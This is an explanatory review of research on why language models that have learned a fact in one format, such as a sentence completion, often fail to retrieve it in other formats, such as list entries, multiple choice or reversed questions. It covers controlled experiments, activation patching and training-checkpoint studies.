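# Task-bound and format-independent knowledge in neural networks: why a model can know a fact and fail to use it in another task

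## What it means to know a fact in one task and not in another

A language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of writing to predict the next piece of a text. In doing so, it also learns facts. For example, most models complete "The capital of France is" with "Paris". But a model that has learned a fact often fails to use it in some of the tasks it can otherwise do.

In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) train a model on sentences of the form "The capital of X is Y", where X is an invented country and Y an invented city. The trained model completes "The capital of X is" with Y nearly every time, but it almost never produces Y after the list entry "- Capital of X:".

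A *task format* is the way someone asks for a fact or uses it, such as completing a sentence, choosing among four options, or judging a statement true or false. Some formats differ only in wording, like the two prompts about the capital. Others require a different operation on the fact, such as picking the one wrong answer out of a list. Knowledge is *task-bound* if a model can use it only in the task or format in which it learned it, and *format-independent* if the model can use it in any task it is able to do. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) calls this second property task-invariance. Throughout, "know" means to produce the right answer reliably, without implying belief or understanding.

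### Inside the model

The *weights* of a network are the numbers that training adjusts, hundreds of millions of them in a small language model and many billions in a large one. They stay fixed while the model answers a question, so anything the model retains from its training text must be stored in them. *In-context information* is in the input, and the model can use it only while it remains there.

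*Fine-tuning* means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. It changes the weights by the same kind of procedure as the original training. Researchers use it to add new facts to a model under controlled conditions, as in the experiment with the invented capitals.

The model reads text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a stack of layers. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for each position in the text, and this vector is the *hidden state*. The hidden state **h** at the last layer and last position decides what comes next, through the formula

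p(next token) = softmax(**Wh** + **b**).

Here **W** is a table of weights with one row per token in the vocabulary, **b** is a list of fixed offsets, and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities that sum to one.

A *linear probe* is a simple predictor trained to read a quantity off the hidden states. To read a city's latitude, for example, the probe computes **u·h** + c from the hidden state **h**. The researcher fits **u** and c on some cities and tests the probe on others. If it predicts latitude well for the test cities, the hidden states contain latitude in an easily readable form.

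It does not follow that the model uses latitude for anything. The vector **u** belongs to the researcher's probe, and the later layers of the model read the hidden state through weights of their own. Suppose a hidden state had only two entries, and the later layers multiplied the second by zero. A probe might read latitude perfectly off that second entry, and yet one could overwrite the entry with any number at all and the model's answer would stay the same. (A failed linear probe settles little either, since the information may be there in a form that no linear predictor can read.)

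To find out what the model uses, researchers have to intervene. In *activation patching*, they replace a hidden state in one run of the model with a hidden state from elsewhere, usually another run, and observe how the output changes. Jang and colleagues run their model on the list entry, where it fails, and on the full statement, where it succeeds. They then copy the hidden state just before the answer from the successful run into the failing one and let the remaining layers finish the computation. The model then usually gives the right capital. Inserting a random vector of the same size in the same place does not restore the answer, and neither does a swap at the position of the country's name, so the effect depends on that particular state at that position.

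Elhelo and colleagues point out that a patch can restore an answer even if the patched components don't hold the whole fact, because other weights may contribute. They pair patching with *ablation*, which sets chosen components to zero to see what the model can no longer do.

### One store or many lookups

We can picture the knowledge in a model's weights in two ways. In the first, the model stores each fact once, and every task that needs the fact uses that stored copy. If the facts are related, as the positions of cities or of pieces on a board are, the shared store would be a *world model*, an internal representation of the state of things underlying the data. In the second, the model has a *task-specific lookup* for each task, made up of associations or rules that produce correct answers in that task and serve no other purpose.

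A neural network could store a map of 100 cities as two coordinates per city, 200 numbers in all, and calculate distances, areas and angles from them. Another could memorise the 4,950 distances between pairs of cities. Both would give the same answers to questions about distance. Suppose they are then asked for the angle at one city between the lines to two others. The first network can calculate it from the coordinates. The three distances between the cities also determine the angle, but the second network only looks distances up and has no step for calculating an angle from them. It therefore fails at the new task even though it has all the information it needs.

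The first picture comes from *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*, by Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019). They suggested that a language model might stand in for a knowledge base, a database of three-part facts such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). They turned each fact into a sentence with a gap, "Dante was born in ___", and counted the fact as known if the model filled the gap correctly. The best model of the time, Google's BERT-large, ranked the right word first for 32.3 percent of about 34,000 facts. For one-to-one relations such as "capital of", the figure was 74.5 percent. A conventional system that extracted facts from text, with generous help in matching names, reached 33.8 percent overall. The scores are now outdated, but people still compare language models to databases.

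Petroni and colleagues wrote one sentence template per relation by hand. They knew that another template would sometimes have worked better, so they called their scores a lower bound on what the models knew. That reasoning already relies on the first picture, since it treats the fact as stored in the model and the wording as affecting how well it can be retrieved. The researchers were more cautious about correct answers, warning that BERT might have produced some of them only because it had learned which names tend to appear together.

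Elhelo and colleagues reason that if all tasks draw on one store of facts, a model that can produce a fact in one format should produce it in every other format it can handle. If each task instead has its own lookup, success in one format is only weak evidence of success in another, and the model may have to learn the same fact again for the new format.

Success in a second format on such a test is weak evidence for a shared store, because the model may have learned the fact twice. Failure is direct evidence against a store that every task can use, but it does not prove that the weights hold separate copies, because a single store that only some prompts can access would produce the same failure. The patching result with the capitals looks more like an access problem, since the model already stored the fact and changing one hidden state was enough to retrieve it. Behaviour alone cannot distinguish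 between these two explanations, so many experiments on this subject also examine the model's internals.

Psychologists have studied a similar question in people. In 1973 Tulving and Thomson proposed the principle of encoding specificity, according to which a cue helps recall only to the extent that its content became part of the memory when the memory formed. They wrote that "what is stored determines what retrieval cues are effective" (quoted in the review *Using Self-Generated Cues to Facilitate Recall*). In 1977 Morris, Bransford and Franks added transfer-appropriate processing, the idea that people remember best when the test requires the same kind of thinking as the study did. According to Matuschak's summary of their experiment in *Transfer-appropriate processing*, people who had studied words by rhyme did better than people who had studied them by meaning when the test was also about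 rhymes, even though rhyming is the shallower way to study. *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise* gives the example of learning to drive, where reading the driver's manual is ideal practice for the written exam and time behind the wheel is ideal practice for driving. Elhelo and colleagues draw the parallel with language models, but leave open whether the formats in which facts appear in training make a model's knowledge task-bound.

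### An early measurement of the gap

In *Measuring the Knowledge Acquisition-Utilization Gap in Pre-trained Language Models*, Kazemnejad, Rezagholizadeh and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how much of its knowledge a model can use. They argued that a model may not use a fact in a task even if its parameters contain that fact. The same caution applies to what probes find in a model.

They first collect the facts that a model already produces correctly without further training, and discard the rest. They then use the remaining facts to build a new task, in which the model has to pick the sentence that answers a question. If the question is where Barack Obama graduated, the right sentence says that he graduated from Harvard, while a wrong one might say that he graduated from Stanford or that Bill Gates graduated from Harvard. Finally, they fine-tune the model on this task with 60 percent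 of the facts and test it on the other 40 percent. The wording of questions and sentences varies at random, so matching words doesn't help. The model can already produce every fact in the test, so it would score close to 1 if it could use all of them in the new task.

Models with about 125 million parameters, from four families, scored between 0.78 and 0.82. They had produced only 34 to 47 percent of the original facts, so they could both produce and use only 28 to 37 percent. Accuracy fell much further when the test facts involved kinds of relation that the fine-tuning had left out. Larger models, up to 13 billion parameters, produced more facts but were hardly better at using the ones they had. In Meta's OPT family, the smallest model could produce 34 percent of the facts, and only the version a hundred times larger could use that many in the new task.

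Models that scored 0.8 were plainly using most of what they knew, since the right sentence was among hundreds of wrong ones and guessing would have scored close to zero. Each model also needed a new output component to rank sentences, and this component started from random values. Some of the errors may therefore have occurred because the model had only partly learned to rank, rather than from knowledge it couldn't use. The study tested an earlier generation of models, but its lasting contribution is to test a model only on facts it has already shown it can produce.

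### The held-out format test

A *held-out format* is a task format in which the tested facts never appeared during training. The model may know the format well from other facts. To call a piece of knowledge task-bound, one needs four findings about it:

1. The model retrieves the fact in the format in which it learned it.
2. The model can do the target task on other facts.
3. The model can do the target task on this fact when the information is in the input.
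4. The model fails at the target task on this fact from memory alone.

The fourth finding means little without the other three. The model may never have learned the fact if the first is missing, or may not know the task if the second is. The third helps rule out the possibility that something about this fact makes the task hard, such as an awkward name or an ambiguous question.

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, make much the same argument using a single sentence about two philosophers. (They borrow the term "latent learning" from old experiments with rats in mazes.) They write x for a text, t for a question about it and f(x, t) for the right answer. The model trains on x, t and f(x, t). A second question, t′, also has an answer that follows from x, and the model has learned from other examples how to answer questions of that kind. They claim that training on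 x with t will not in general enable the model to answer t′ when x is not in its input.

Let x be "Plato taught Aristotle". There are then four conditions:

| Condition | Text in the input | Question | Right answer | Predicted result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, with context | "Plato taught Aristotle." | Who did Plato teach? | Aristotle | Correct |
| Forward, without context | None | Who did Plato teach? | Aristotle | Correct |
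| Reversed, with context | "Plato taught Aristotle." | Who taught Aristotle? | Plato | Correct |
| Reversed, without context | None | Who taught Aristotle? | Plato | Wrong |

The first condition matches training, and the model can answer either by reading the sentence or by recalling the fact. The second removes the sentence, so a right answer shows that the fact is stored in the weights. The third requires the model to reverse the relation, which it can do when the sentence is there to read. The model can therefore recall the fact and reverse the relation separately, but Lampinen and colleagues expect it to fail the last condition, which requires both at once.

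A right answer in that last condition would be a simple case of *out-of-context reasoning*, which means drawing a conclusion from information that appeared only in the training data and not in the current input. It matters whether the model has to answer at once, because many models can first write out a *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate steps. A model that first writes "Plato taught Aristotle" has put the sentence into its own input and is then working under the third condition. This may be a good way to get the answer, but it no longer tests what the model can do directly from its weights.

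### Controls

This test would not work for Plato and Aristotle with an ordinary language model. Its training text will have stated that Plato taught Aristotle many times in both directions, so a correct answer to the reversed question would not show that the model had reversed the fact itself. The simplest solution is to invent the facts, as Jang and colleagues do with their countries. Another is to check first what the model knows, as Kazemnejad and colleagues do.

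The most laborious remedy is to remove real facts from the training text. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model that had learned facts in English could produce them in Persian after further training on Persian text that lacked those facts. They first deleted every sentence that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Einstein and physics, but the remaining text still contained enough clues to give the fact away. So they also tried deleting every sentence that mentioned Einstein. A model trained on that text might fail because it has never seen Einstein's name in Persian, or because it has had less text to learn from. To check the first possibility, they trained another model on text in which neutral sentences containing the name replaced the deleted ones. To check the second, they trained one on text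 that had lost a similar amount at random but kept all the facts. Under the strictest conditions, most of the facts that the model knew in English did not carry over into Persian.

Scores also need to be corrected for guessing. A model that knows nothing will get about a quarter of four-option questions and half of true-or-false questions right, but almost none in free completion. One common correction is (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance). An accuracy of 62.5 percent then becomes 0.5 with four options but only 0.25 on true-or-false questions, so the same raw score can reflect very different amounts of knowledge. Elhelo and colleagues correct for chance when they compare formats. They also move the right option through every position in the list, so that a model that tends to choose the first option gains no advantage.

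Associative shortcuts are harder to rule out. A model that has never learned where an Iranian poet was born can still pick Shiraz over Oslo, Lima and Toronto from the poet's name alone. Oji and colleagues therefore test each fact twice, first against random wrong answers and then against wrong answers close to the right one, such as other Iranian cities. Performance was much lower against the close ones, so a good part of the apparent transfer had been association. Lampinen and colleagues found something similar with reversed facts. If all the other birds in the data have wings, a model can work out that eagles have wings without using any statement about eagles and wings. An ordinary model did fairly well on reversals when such clues were available, but worse when the wrong options shared the right one's associations. A test that allows these shortcuts will make knowledge look more format-independent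 than it is.

The last control is to word the question in several ways, because a model can fail on one clumsy sentence even when it knows the fact. Elhelo and colleagues write ten paraphrases for each task and set of facts. Oji and colleagues average over five sentence templates, and the choice of template changed accuracy by no more than 5.2 points for any of their models. But averaging over wordings is unsuitable when a study is about the effect of wording, because it hides that effect. For the invented capitals, it would have combined the near-perfect score on the full statement with the near-zero score on the list entry, making it look as if the model half knew its facts. Jang and colleagues report each form of the request separately.

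## Facts learned as statements and asked for in other forms

Invented facts let researchers control exactly which statements and questions a model has seen. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and trained small language models from scratch on text about them.

### Biographies for everyone, questions for half

Each person had a six-sentence biography giving a date of birth, a birthplace, a university, a subject of study, an employer and the city of the employer's headquarters. One biography starts "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996" and from then on calls her "she". The researchers drew every fact at random except the headquarters city, which follows from the employer. Anya's university, for example, gives no clue to her employer. They also wrote questions, such as what Anya's birth city is. The training data included everyone's biography,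 but questions and answers about only half the people. The test used questions about the other half, whose facts the model had seen only in biographies.

Accuracy depended heavily on when the model saw the questions. A model trained on biographies and questions mixed together from the start answered 86.6 percent of the test questions correctly, while one that learned the biographies first and the questions later, in fine-tuning, answered 9.7 percent. The second approach is closer to how developers usually build chat models. The second model could reproduce the biographies almost word for word, and after fine-tuning it answered questions about the first half of the people almost perfectly. Using a model more than five times larger didn't solve the problem, and neither did well over a thousand passes through the biographies. Forgetting doesn't explain the failure, because accuracy stayed low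 when the researchers froze the original weights and trained only a small addition to them.

What did help was variety in the biographies:

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers after fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| One, sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, sentences in a random order | 4.4% |
| The same sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, sentences in a fixed order | 41% |
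| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained probes to read each fact off the hidden states at different points in a biography. With one biography per person, a probe for the employer was right about 2 percent of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100 percent. The model had learned, roughly, that someone born on October 2, 1996, in Princeton, who studied communications at MIT, worked at Meta, rather than linking Meta to Anya's name alone. A question about Anya supplies only her name, without the other details the model needs to recall her employer. The model gave the correct date of birth, the one fact that always came straight after the name, for 33 percent of the test people, but did poorly on the other facts.

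When each person had five reworded and reshuffled biographies, the probes could read all six facts almost perfectly before the biography stated them. No other sentence reliably came before the employer any more, so the model had to attach the employer to the name. A second set of probes, given only the person's name, succeeded on much the same datasets as the fine-tuned models.

Varied biographies of some people also improved the model's accuracy on others who had only one biography each. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people, whom they called celebrities, to the training data with five varied biographies each, and fine-tuned the model on questions about the celebrities alone. Accuracy on the original people, whose single biographies had not changed, rose from 4.4 to 86.8 percent. Replacing the celebrity biographies with ordinary text from Wikipedia and books did not produce this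 improvement. The model had apparently learned from the celebrity biographies a way of storing biographies that it applied to everyone.

### Was she born in an even month?

In Part 3.2 of the same series, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) examined whether models that can recall a fact from a name can also do simple things with it. They took models trained on the varied biographies, which could produce nearly everyone's date of birth and 98 percent of the subjects of study, and fine-tuned them on questions that needed one further step, such as whether Anya was born in an even month, or which of two people was born in a later month. They also gave each of the 100 subjects of study an arbitrary "luckiness" score from 0 to 99 and asked about those scores. As before, they tested the models on people who had not appeared in the fine-tuning questions.

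Some models had to answer immediately, while others learned to write the relevant fact first, as in "October. Yes", a very short chain of thought.

| Question | People in fine-tuning | Chance | Answering at once | Writing the fact first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Born in an even month? | 10,000 | 50.0% | 75.9% | 94.2% |
| Born in an even month? | 50,000 | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Born in a later month than someone else? | 50,000 | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
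| Studied a luckier subject than someone else? | 50,000 | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| Remainder when the subject's luckiness is divided by 5? | 50,000 | 20.0% | 31.6% | 99.3% |
| Luckiness score of the subject? | 50,000 | 1.0% | 91.7% | 99.0% |

The model needed tens of thousands of examples to reliably classify months as odd or even without writing the month down, although there are only twelve months. In a larger experiment with five million people, its accuracy at judging which of two subjects was luckier stayed close to chance even after 2.5 million examples.

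The last two rows show that the model finds it easier to name one score out of a hundred than one remainder out of five. Each score belongs to exactly one subject, so the model can learn it as another name for the subject, and Allen-Zhu and Li treat this task as a rephrasing. Each remainder, however, is shared by twenty unrelated subjects. To name the remainder for a new person, the model has to recall the subject and then look up its group, all before producing a word. When it writes "Communications" first, the subject becomes part of the input, and the model can read it there instead of relying on memory when it looks up the group.

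This also shows that the model had learned the second step. It could recall the month and sort months into odd and even, but it often failed when it had to do both without writing out the month. Practice at recalling facts made almost no difference (76.4 percent against 75.9 for even months with 10,000 people). Including written-out facts in half the fine-tuning examples didn't help much either when the model was not allowed to write them out in the test. A model that correctly gave a whole date of birth often failed when asked only for the year. The year comes last in the American format, and the model seemed unable to give it without first giving the month and day.

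OpenAI's GPT-4 had a similar weakness with real people. It gave the right date of birth for 99 percent of 4,779 celebrities on Wikipedia, but when it had to say immediately whether they were born in an even month, it was right only 50.7 percent of the time. In a later version of the paper, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) reported that GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-405B, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 3.7 still failed on their examples, and suggested that the limitation might be inherent to models of this type. That suggestion now looks too strong. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro, without writing anything first, answered 60 percent of two-step questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. The even-month results had already suggested that such tasks were very difficult rather than impossible.

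The two biography studies found different obstacles. In the first, the model never linked the fact to the name. In the second, it did, but could not perform a further operation on the fact. Neither study isolates the simplest case, in which the model has linked the fact to the name and only has to give that fact in answer to a differently worded question.

### Learning the request before the fact

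Jang and colleagues set up this case with invented capitals. In ordinary fine-tuning, a model learns a fact and the sentence that states it at the same time. If it then fails on a differently worded request, it may have learned the fact only weakly, or it may not know how to get from the new request to the fact. The researchers separated these two possibilities by training in two stages.

The experiment used Pythia-410M, a small open model with about 410 million parameters, and 2,000 invented pairs of countries and capitals. In the first stage, one copy of the model was trained on 1,000 of these facts in five forms: the plain statement, the entry "Capital of A: B", a question with its answer, a short dialogue between a user and an assistant, and the command "Name the capital of A: B". Another copy was trained on the same 1,000 facts only as statements, in an equal amount of text. In the second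 stage, both copies were trained on the other 1,000 facts using identical text, which gave every fact as a statement of the form "The capital of X is Y". Each fact appeared about eleven times, among sentences from Wikipedia.

The test covered 300 of the facts from the second stage. None of the test requests had appeared in either stage, except the statement itself. Each figure is the share of capitals the model produced exactly, averaged over eight training runs.

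| Request | Statements only in stage one | Five forms in stage one |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of X is | 0.995 | 0.997 |
| I know that the capital of X is | 0.987 | 0.998 |
| The capital city of X is | 0.885 | 0.885 |
| The city that is the capital of X is | 0.895 | 0.801 |
| X's capital is | 0.039 | 0.165 |
| X capital: | 0.000 | 0.227 |
| - Capital of X: | 0.000 | 0.977 |
| The capital of X: | 0.024 | 0.993 |

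Both models learned the new facts equally well as statements and were about equally confident in the right answer. Yet the statement-only model failed every time on the list entry, while the other almost never failed. The second stage of training was identical for both, so this difference must come from what they had learned before they saw any of the tested facts. Even after four times as much training in the second stage, the statement-only model still scored 0.000 on the list entry.

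A model evidently doesn't need true facts, or even facts about capitals, to learn that a colon after a country's name can call for an answer. To check whether the five-form model had simply learned more about capitals, the researchers repeated the first stage with every country paired with some other country's capital, and with the facts written only as "Capital of A: B" entries. Training on these wrong facts still raised later accuracy on the list entry from 0.000 to 0.639, and training on currencies instead of capitals raised it to 0.900. The amounts of text were not equal in these comparisons, so the gap between 0.639 and 0.977 doesn't measure how much correctness matters.

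This also works with few examples. In another experiment, the researchers skipped the five-form stage and instead wrote a small share of the second-stage facts in the five forms, leaving the tested facts as statements. Accuracy on the list entry was 0.381 with 5 percent of the facts in those forms and 0.744 with 20 percent. When they rewrote 5 percent as other full sentences, such as "X's capital is Y", accuracy was 0.003.

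The statement-only model's accuracy depended mainly on the last few words before the answer. Putting an unrelated thirty-token passage before the request changed little, but replacing the colon of the list entry with "is" raised accuracy from 0.000 to 0.948. Across sixteen requests, average accuracy rose with how much of the ending matched the training sentence. It was 0.02 for requests that shared only the final "is", 0.42 for those that also kept the country's name just before it, 0.59 for those ending in "of X is", and 0.97 for those ending in "capital of X is". This is why the bulleted fragment "- Capital of X is" worked, while "X's capital is" almost never did, even though a human would read it as nearly identical to the training sentence.

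### The state just before the answer

Because the last words of the request mattered so much, the researchers looked at the hidden state at its last position, where the model has to produce the answer. They call this the *context state*. The previous section described the basic result of swapping it, and the details show what it does and doesn't contain.

Replacing the state at the colon of the list entry with the state saved at the "is" of the statement, at the fourth layer, raises the statement-only model's accuracy from 0.000 to 0.963. Putting the list entry's state into the statement lowers accuracy from 0.997 to 0.023.

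This alone would not prove much, because the model might have begun to work out the answer, Y, by the time it reached "is", and the swap would then carry Y across. So Jang and colleagues took the saved state from a sentence about a different country. The model still produced the capital of X, the country in the list entry, 95.1 percent of the time. With a state from "The currency of X is", it did so 94.6 percent of the time.

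The swapped state was saved while the model was reading about another country, so it contains nothing about Y. Y must have come from the model's weights, by way of the name X, which was still in the list entry. (At every layer, the model can draw on the hidden states of earlier positions through a mechanism called attention, so the country's name stays available after the swap.) In these models, then, the fact was stored and attached to the country's name, but the request failed to retrieve it. The swapped state supplied whatever the later layers needed to retrieve the capital.

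The model seems to start from the final word, "is", and build on it something closer to "now give a fact about the thing just named". At the first layer, the state carries only the word "is", so swapping the state there amounts to swapping the colon for "is". To test later layers, the researchers took a state from "The weather today is", which ends in the same word but names no country. At the fourth layer, this state restored 73.4 percent of the capitals. Two layers later, it restored only 1.8 percent, while states from sentences that did name a country still restored 70 to 78 percent.

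Most of this effect lies along a single direction in the space of hidden states. To find it, the researchers had the model read "The value of X is" and "The value of X:" for many countries, and took the average difference **d** between the context states. Neither prompt mentions capitals. They scaled **d** to a suitable length and added it to the context state of the failing request:

**h**′ = **h** + *s* **d**/|**d**|

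Here **h** is the state above the colon, and *s* is the length of the average difference between the states of the statement and the list entry. Making this same addition for every country raised accuracy on the list entry from 0.000 to 0.921 and on "The capital of X:" from 0.024 to 0.983. The average difference between the statement and list states restored 0.945 by itself, but removing this direction from it left only 0.010. A direction from a model trained on capitals also worked on birth years in another model, and vice versa.

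The direction is, in effect, the difference between "is" and a colon. A model that learned its facts after "is" has trouble recalling them after a colon, and one can correct this without changing the facts. The direction does not control recall in general, and the narrower finding is easier to believe.

### Moving the state while the model learns

All these interventions take place after training. Jang and colleagues also asked whether the context state during learning affects how a model can retrieve the fact later. They took the statement-only model and trained it on the usual statements about the new capitals. But while it read each statement, they often moved the context state towards the one that another form of request would have produced. They picked the form at random for each line, from the list entry, the "Capital of A: B" entry and the question, and left some lines alone. For a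 form *f*, they added

**d***f* = (average state for form *f*) − (average state for the statement),

with both averages taken over facts from the first stage. The model never saw any of the new facts in another form.

After training, they stopped shifting the model's state and prompted it for the capitals as usual. Accuracy on "The capital of X:" was 0.943, compared with 0.024 after normal training and 0.100 after training with random shifts of the same size. Accuracy on the statement itself was unchanged. The improvement probably occurs because training adjusts the weights to produce the right capital from whatever state the model is in at the time. If that state resembles the one a colon produces, the model also learns to give the capital after a colon.

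The shift worked better than writing out 5 percent of the facts in the five forms, which gave 0.718 on the same request. The researchers chose "The capital of X:" for this test because they had not used its state to compute the shifts. But the three forms they did use also end in a colon, so the test shows transfer to a new sentence with a familiar ending, not that the facts had become available however one asks for them.

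### How far the result reaches

The five-form model has the same limitation. It answered "X's capital is" for only 16.5 percent of the facts and "X capital:" for 22.7 percent, and it did worse than the statement-only model on "The city that is the capital of X is". The first two requests share no pair of neighbouring tokens with any of the five forms in the first stage. What the model had learned from those forms carried over to new facts, but only for requests that locally resembled the forms. Its knowledge was still task-bound by the definition in the previous section, though it covered more formats. Every request in the experiment was for the capital of a given country, and none required the model to choose among options, judge a claim, or name the country from its capital.

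The contrast between the two kinds of training also appeared in other small models. Five-form training raised accuracy on the list entry from 4.0 to 99.7 percent in Pythia-1.4B and from 4.8 to 99.7 percent in Meta's Llama-3.2-1B. The contrast also held for currencies, populations and founders of organisations. The statement-only model did better on birth years, getting 34.4 percent right on the list entry, apparently because a year readily follows a colon.

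After training on statements alone, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B already answered the list entry for 60.3 percent of the facts, leaving a smaller gap than in Pythia. Adding the single direction raised this to 99.3 percent. But when that direction was removed from the full difference between the states, accuracy was still 94.4 percent, whereas in Pythia it had fallen to almost nothing. Putting the list state into the statement lowered accuracy only to 55.0 percent. Qwen evidently had more than one way to retrieve a fact after a colon, probably learned in its original training. Jang and colleagues expect the effect to depend on what a model has already learned about a form of request, and a large model trained on a lot of text with lists, tables and dialogues will have learned most of these forms.

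Evidence from larger models and real facts supports the general idea that models can fail to reach what they know, but not this particular mechanism. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) asked 16 open models, with up to 72 billion parameters, ordinary trivia questions. When a model answered wrongly, they supplied the first token of the right answer and let it continue. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers of at least two tokens, depending on the model. Larger models made fewer errors, but the share that the first token could correct hardly fell with size. A random first token made the results worse.

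Unlike the swapped states in the capitals experiment, the first token of an answer is also a clue, which a model could use to guess something it had never learned. Sok and colleagues therefore looked for other signs that the models knew the answers. They found that the models could solve most of the questions that the clue had helped them answer without it, if they were allowed to reason in writing and try several times. Many of these errors therefore look like failures to start on a stored answer. The study doesn't establish whether the wording of the question contributed to them.

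Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found evidence that a question's wording does not play a large part in whether a model recalls a fact. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could produce it after reading the original article up to that point, and as known if it could also answer four separate questions about it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third. The researchers wrote each question in two versions, one close to Wikipedia's wording and one in more natural language. Across 104 statistical comparisons, the version made no significant difference. The failures were concentrated on obscure facts and on questions that reversed the direction of the original sentence.

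This does not contradict the capitals experiment, since both versions were complete questions, which are very common in these models' training data. It does suggest that few errors in practice come from small changes in format, such as a colon in place of "is". A sharp failure of that sort requires both a fact that the model has seen in only one form and a kind of request that was rare in its training, and large models seldom face both at once. Obscure facts come closest to meeting these conditions. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5 percent of the facts from the least visited pages and 99.5 percent of those from the most visited, but it could directly recall only 63.3 percent of the encoded facts from the first group and 84.6 percent from the second. Facts from little-read pages have probably appeared in fewer wordings, like the facts in the single biographies.

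These lost facts may also differ from the invented capitals in what they are linked to. To test whether a model had encoded a fact, Calderon and colleagues gave it the preceding text of the article, typically about a hundred words. The biography model that had seen one biography per person would have passed such a test easily, because it could name Anya's employer after reading the four facts that always came first, though it could not do so from her name alone. An encoded fact that a model fails to recall may therefore be linked to the right name but not retrieved by that form of request, like the capitals, or linked to the surrounding text, like the facts in the single biographies. Reasoning before the answer recovered 40 to 65 percent of these facts in the models built to reason, compared with at most a fifth of the facts they had not encoded. That is strong evidence that the information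 is in the weights, but written reasoning could help in either case, by turning the request into a more familiar one or by recreating some of the text to which the fact is linked.

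## The same fact tracked through six question formats

The requests in the capitals experiment all asked the model to name a country's capital, though in different words. Elhelo and colleagues compared formats that require different operations on a fact. They also used real facts that models had learned in pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text. This reduces control, since nobody knows in which forms each fact appeared in a model's training data, but it shows whether the gap also exists for facts learned in the normal way.

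The facts belong to five relations: a country and its capital, a country and its official language, a landmark and its country, a company and its headquarters city, and a person and the instrument they play. The researchers asked for each fact in six formats.

| Format | Example | Score by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Completion | The capital city of France is | About 0% |
| Fill in the blank | The capital city of France is ___. | About 0% |
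| Open question | What is the capital city of France? | About 0% |
| Multiple choice | The same question, with Paris, Hanoi, Brasília and Sofia as options | 25% |
| Negated choice | What is NOT the capital city of France? Dublin or Paris | 50% |
| True or false | The capital city of France is Paris. | 50% |

The model has to generate the answer in the first three formats, and choose between answers or judge a given one in the other three.

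### When a fact should appear

OLMo-3-7B is an open model whose developers published copies saved at many points in its training, known as checkpoints. Elhelo and colleagues tested 105 of them on 230 facts to see when the model first got each fact right in each format. A single store should make a fact available in every format that the model can handle, and during training this becomes a claim about timing, which they call the co-emergence hypothesis. For a fact *f* and a format *t*, it predicts that

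E(*f*, *t*) ≤ max(E(*f*, other formats), E(*t*)).

Here E(*f*, *t*) is the first checkpoint at which the model reliably gives fact *f* in format *t*, and E(*f*, other formats) is the first at which it gives *f* in any other format. E(*t*) is the first checkpoint at which it can answer questions in format *t*. By the later of E(*f*, other formats) and E(*t*), the model has the fact and can handle the format, so it should be able to give *f* in format *t*.

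Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the model can do open questions from checkpoint 8 and first gets Kenya's capital right at checkpoint 12, by filling in a blank. The deadline for answering the open question about this fact is then checkpoint 12, so a first right answer at checkpoint 30 violates the hypothesis. If the model can't do true-or-false questions until checkpoint 90, the deadline for that format is checkpoint 90, and a wrong judgement about Nairobi at checkpoint 50 doesn't count against the hypothesis.

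The researchers counted a fact as retrieved when the model gave the first token of the right answer an average probability above 0.6, after correction for guessing. They counted the model as able to do a format once it retrieved a quarter of the facts in that format. For each fact, they excluded the format in which the model first retrieved it, since there was no earlier success to carry over. They also excluded 175 cases in which the model missed the deadline but had meanwhile become unable to retrieve the fact in the other formats or could no longer do the target format. This left 1,031 fact-format pairs.

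### Half the deadlines missed

OLMo-3-7B missed the deadline in 47.9 percent of these cases, and the larger OLMo-3.1-32B missed it in 50.3 percent of a similar number of cases. Counting the 175 dropped cases as violations would raise the smaller model's rate to about 55 percent. Changing the threshold has little effect on the smaller model's rate (50.9 percent at 0.4 and 49.2 percent at 0.8). The larger model's rate falls to 44.7 percent at 0.4 and 33.5 percent at 0.8, although the strictest threshold leaves only about two-thirds as many cases to test.

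The results for OLMo-3-7B varied widely between formats:

| Format | Model can do it from | Facts that met the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | Step 99,000 | 72.3% |
| True or false | The last stage before chat training | 65.3% |
| Open question | Step 85,000 | 49.7% |
| Fill in the blank | Step 70,000 | 47.4% |
| Negated choice | Step 868,000 | 41.9% |
| Completion | Step 70,000 | 31.9% |

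Oddly, completion comes last, although it is the format closest to ordinary text. This may be partly because a sentence starting "The capital city of France is" can continue in many ways, such as "located on the Seine", so a model that knows the capital may still give "Paris" a probability below 0.6. Calderon and colleagues added a direct question to their own completion test to deal with this ambiguity. With the threshold at 0.8, OLMo-3-7B never retrieved even a quarter of the facts by completion. But leaving out completion as a target lowers the overall violation rate only to about 45 percent, so most of the violations have another cause.

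The format the model masters first also matters. Facts it could already produce by completion appeared on time in the second format in 62 to 94 percent of cases, depending on that format. For facts it could only pick out in multiple-choice or negated questions, the range was 3 to 42 percent, except when the second format was true or false. Elhelo and colleagues suggest that choosing an answer takes less knowledge than producing one, since a loose association can be enough to pick the right option.

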